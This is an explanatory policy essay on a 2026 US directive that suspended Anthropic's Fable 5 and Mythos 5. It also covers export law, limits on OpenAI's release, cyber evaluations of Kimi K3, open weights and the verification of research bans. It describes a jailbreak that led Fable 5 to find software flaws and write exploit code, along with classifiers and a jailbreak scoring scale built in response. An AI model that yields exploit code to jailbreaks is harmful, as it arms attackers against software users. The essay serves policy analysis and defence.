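Licensing also restricts only the companies a government can reach. Opponents say that if the United States slows its own developers, China will overtake them. An analysis in Lawfare rejects this argument, along with the idea that America can stay ahead by denying its best models to rivals. How much a national licence helps foreign competitors depends on how good their models are and how soon they arrive. This became an urgent practical question in June 2026.

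### The directive of 12 June

On 2 June 2026 the White House issued an executive order on advanced AI. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* reports that the order set up voluntary reviews of frontier models before release and explicitly avoided mandatory licensing. A week later Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. Fable 5 has strong safeguards for general use. Mythos 5 has fewer, and Anthropic offered it only to a small group of partners for defending computer systems.

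On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring a licence before any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, could access either model. The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, and the Miami Herald reports that the letter threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties." Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it was disabling both models for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

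The government and Anthropic agreed that someone had found a jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's safeguards, but disagreed about how serious it was. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) sets out both accounts. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said a trusted partner had demonstrated a jailbreak that could make a cyber weapon work, and that the administration acted only after Anthropic refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the jailbreak was narrow and had exposed a few minor software flaws that other public models could also find.

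Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later reported that researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code demonstrating how to exploit the flaw. When Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models, Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the demonstration code.

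Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but if it is right, the government withdrew Fable 5 over something people could already do with competitors' models. The government may have worried more about what a better jailbreak would reveal, since Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share underlying abilities. It gave no public explanation that would settle this.

On 26 June the department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for a group of American organisations. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) puts the group at more than 100 companies and federal agencies. The department lifted the licence requirement for both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

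By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers. It blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but also stopped more harmless requests during ordinary programming. The company made four commitments:

- Government testers would get early access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards.
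- Anthropic would quickly tell officials about serious jailbreaks and patterns of misuse.
- It would provide staff and computing power for joint security research.
- It would help develop a voluntary security standard for the whole industry.

It also began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common way to score jailbreaks. Under the draft, a jailbreak is more serious if it adds a lot to what existing tools can do, works for many kinds of attack, takes little effort to use and is easy to find. A shared scale might have helped in June, when officials and the company looked at the same demonstration and reached opposite conclusions.

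### Is using a model an export?

The Commerce Department can privately tell a company that it needs a licence for a particular export, with immediate effect, and has often done so with chips. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) calls the breadth of the Anthropic order unprecedented because it covered every foreign national in the world.

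Export law clearly covers sending controlled technology abroad. It also covers "deemed exports", which means releasing technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States. Giving a foreign employee a copy of Fable 5's weights would probably count. An ordinary user, however, only gets answers to questions, and the weights stay on Anthropic's servers.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that such an exchange releases the model's technology. In 2016 the department said potential access to technology is not a release if it reveals nothing about how the technology works. Its rules on deemed exports also exclude object code, the machine-readable form of a program, even though an expert can sometimes recover the source code from it. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* cites a 2014 opinion in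 which the department said using software online is not an export if the user doesn't download it.

The government's best reply may be that access lets rivals distil a model, which does transfer some of its capability. But distillation resembles reconstructing source code from object code, which the rules don't treat as a release.

Another possibility is to treat a model's answers as exports. The regulations define technology as information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item, which could include instructions for a cyber weapon. Rozenshtein thinks this definition arguably covers some of a model's answers. But the letter named the models, not particular answers, and the law firm Mayer Brown (2026) points out that it never identified which controlled items the models were needed for. The letter also cited a rule about military intelligence in certain countries, including China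 and Russia, even though its restrictions applied to foreigners from every country.

In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many legislators thought existing law didn't cover it. The company Legion Legaltech challenged the directive in court on 23 June. The department lifted the requirement a week later, so the courts may never decide whether the department had the power to impose it.

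Anthropic said it supported a government power to block unsafe models, provided Congress created a transparent and fair process based on technical facts. Rozenshtein also wants Congress to write the standards. Without them, a company can't know what would make its next model illegal to offer, and officials can treat similar models differently. Rozenshtein writes that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking skills.

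### A request to OpenAI

The government soon restricted another company's model without a formal order. Two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small set of approved partners, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer," Babu reported for Reuters, citing The Information. OpenAI confirmed on 26 June that customers needed government clearance, Fortune (2026) reported.

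The administration dropped the limits in early July, and OpenAI scheduled the general release for 9 July. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), a White House official denied that the government had given OpenAI approval, saying the company didn't need it. OpenAI could legally have refused, but it had just seen a competitor lose its two best products in an evening. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) questions how voluntary such reviews are after the action against Anthropic.

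For about two weeks, the United States had something close to a licensing system for the most capable models. It needed no new law and no large agency because it dealt with only two companies. It would have been much harder to run with 50 developers, some of them unknown to officials.

### Did the directive stop the capability?

The directive was effective against the models it named. Anthropic held the weights, ran the service and obeyed the law, so a single letter was enough to take a product with hundreds of millions of users out of service within hours, far faster than any chip control works.

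The capability was harder to remove. In tests by the British government's AI Security Institute, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 passed 71.4% of expert-level hacking tasks and Mythos Preview, an earlier version of Mythos, passed 68.6%, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Mythos 5 may have been better than either, but according to a report carried by Hiru News, a source told CNN that OpenAI and the administration considered GPT-5.6 "on par" with Mythos. OpenAI was already previewing GPT-5.6 two weeks after the directive. Restricting only Anthropic would therefore achieve little. Officials could restrain OpenAI too, and did, so American rivals didn't by themselves make the policy useless.

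China's Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July, 34 days after the directive. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, found that it typically matched or trailed Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the flagship version of GPT-5.6, on general benchmarks. It was much worse at hacking. UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, compared it with the best American models, whose safeguards were turned off (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026).

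| Test | Kimi K3 | Best American models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average progress through a simulated 32-step attack on a company network | 17 steps | 28.5 steps |
| Complete attacks in 10 attempts | 1 | 6 and 7 |
| Browser flaws for which the model gained full control to run its own code, out of 41 | 0 | 20 on average |

The simulated network had no active defenders, so even a complete attack doesn't show that a model could break into a well-protected company. Still, the gap was large. In July 2026 nobody outside the United States was known to have publicly released a model with Mythos-level hacking skills. A government that restricted every leading American developer could have delayed public access to those skills by at least a few weeks, but the actual directive covered only one developer and lasted 18 days.

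The directive may also have made copying harder. Kimi K3 came out 37 days after Fable 5, which was available for only about 18 of those days. If Moonshot distilled Fable 5, as Kratsios alleges, the suspension roughly halved the time it had to collect the model's answers. The government gave a different reason for the directive, and nobody has shown how much the suspension affected Kimi K3.

The shutdown also deprived Anthropic's partners of Mythos 5, which they were using for defense, for two weeks. CEPA, a foreign-policy institute, argues that the decision hurt cyber defenders and angered Europeans while Chinese competitors gained ground. A licensing law could avoid some of this by letting known defenders keep access during a dispute, as the government eventually did on 26 June.

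The government gained more from its bargaining power than from the delay. In under three weeks, Anthropic strengthened a safeguard and promised officials earlier access to its models. Some of this built on work Anthropic was already doing, since American and British officials had tested Fable 5's safeguards before its release. But other developers also learned that officials could withdraw a hosted model without warning, which gives them a strong reason to cooperate.

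It may also give customers a reason to prefer models that nobody can withdraw.

### Models that no licence can recall

If Anthropic had published Fable 5's weights on 9 June, the letter would have arrived three days too late, because Anthropic could not have disabled downloaded copies or given them a better classifier. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) reports that open models can also be cheap to use for an attack. In the institute's tests, a long run on the simulated network cost about $46 at advertised prices with Z.AI's GLM-5.2 and about $85 with the Claude models that performed similarly.

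A licence for open weights therefore has to come before publication, from a government with power over the developer. Moonshot said it would publish Kimi K3's weights by 27 July. The British and American testers reported on 23 July that the model's safeguards had not stopped it from attempting cyberattacks. They could warn people, but only the Chinese government could have ordered Moonshot to wait.

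China might one day restrict open-weight models. In a speech on 17 July, President Xi Jinping encouraged open source but also called for AI to remain secure and controllable. Many people took his encouragement as support for publishing weights whatever the risk, but Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, thinks Beijing has not decided how to balance openness and security. Since most of the best open models are Chinese, that decision could matter more than any American licence.

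Three Lawfare articles from autumn 2026 consider what other governments could do. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still help after developers lose control of published weights, but only if governments apply them at the right chokepoints. Meyers (2026), in *Where the Weight Lies*, asks whether a ban on open-weight models could be implemented, and what it would mean for countries that want control over their own technology. Vagle's argument about free speech applies most directly here, because publishing weights resembles publishing a document more than running a service does.

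An American licence could still cover American developers, such as Amazon with its Ergo model, before they publish. The government could also regulate cloud companies that host foreign open models for American customers, and it already controls exports of the chips that developers need to train the next such model. None of these measures would affect someone running a downloaded model on private hardware. American export rules also exempt software that is already widely available, which fits a model anyone can download much better than it fits Fable 5.

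Strict rules for hosted models and none for open ones would give developers an incentive to publish their weights, because regulators could shut down a hosted model overnight but could not recall published weights. An article in Tech Policy Press argues that open models should not be banned, but that their developers, like closed developers, should reduce foreseeable risks. They would have to do this mostly before release, through testing and perhaps by removing dangerous material from the training data.

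### Restricting research

A government that can't recall a dangerous model might try to prevent anyone from learning how to build one. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) asks how countries that had agreed to halt such research could check each other's compliance. He leaves open which research they should ban. He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which supports an international halt to the development of superintelligence.

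Inspecting chips would catch only part of the work. About half of the innovations Barnett studied took fewer than eight H100s to develop, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. Researchers need many more chips to test whether an idea still works in a large model, so inspectors would have a better chance of detecting them at that stage.

Scher's 28 proposed measures therefore deal with people as well as machines. Governments could look for secret projects by using spies, interviewing researchers, running sting operations and paying whistleblowers. An American programme for reporting financial crime gives informants 10–30% of the penalties collected and has paid out over $2 billion since 2010. Countries could also demand inspections at short notice. The Chemical Weapons Convention already lets its members demand such inspections, which the inspected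 country cannot refuse, but no member has ever done so.

Known AI companies would face much closer supervision. Inspectors could work inside them full-time, as they have at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. AI systems could read a company's code and report only suspected violations, which would protect most of its secrets. Companies might have to register research plans and submit papers for review before publication. Inspectors could check every training run on large monitored clusters for unfamiliar methods. A secret team could still invent a new method on a few chips, but it would risk discovery if it used the method on those clusters.

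American law already imposes secrecy on some research. It treats information about nuclear weapon design as classified from the moment someone creates it, and a 1951 law lets the government block the publication of patents that threaten national security. Similar rules would be harder to apply to AI because many researchers share code publicly every day, and the same method may improve both a medical model and a dangerous one. Scher warns that governments could use these powers for political repression or to suppress legitimate research.

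#### How many people would inspectors have to watch?

Scher estimates that tens of thousands of people have skills relevant to frontier AI research. Counting only technical staff at the leading companies lowers the figure to a few thousand, while counting all software engineers and chip-company employees raises it to tens of millions. If one inspector could monitor 20 people, monitoring 30,000 researchers would take 1,500 inspectors, which a group of governments could afford. Monitoring 30 million people would take 1.5 million inspectors and would be close to general surveillance of the software industry.

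A ban would probably leave fewer active researchers. Most people obey the law, investors would leave, and researchers would have trouble recruiting colleagues for work that could send them to prison. Scher guesses that total effort on frontier research would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, though he calls the figure speculative. If progress were proportional to effort, one year of discoveries would then take 10 to 100 years. A few very good researchers might progress much faster than that, especially if they worked for a government with a secret data centre. Scher considers that case the hardest problem.

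AI systems that can do research could undo this calculation. A human expert takes years to train, but anyone with a capable model and enough chips can start thousands of copies at once. OpenAI used about 10,000 AI agents on the Navier–Stokes problem, which is similar to the low end of Scher's estimate for human researchers, though an agent is not yet equal to an expert. A secret project now needs both experts and chips, as Scher points out, but it will need only chips once AI systems can do the research alone.

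Monitoring AI systems closely would raise fewer objections than monitoring people closely. Inspectors could check what models on known clusters were working on, or allow those clusters to run only approved models. But this would work only if inspectors found nearly every relevant cluster, and a small model on a home computer would be almost impossible to detect.

Scher would prefer to prevent models from becoming good at AI research, and to stop such models from spreading if they appear. One possible rule would limit code to 5% of a model's training data and require low scores on tests of research ability. That would also make models worse at ordinary programming, one of their most valuable uses. The rule may already be late, since Claude was leading about a quarter of Anthropic's AI research and development by August 2026. If an open-weight model reaches the same level, governments will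 no longer be able to keep the number of capable researchers small by monitoring people.
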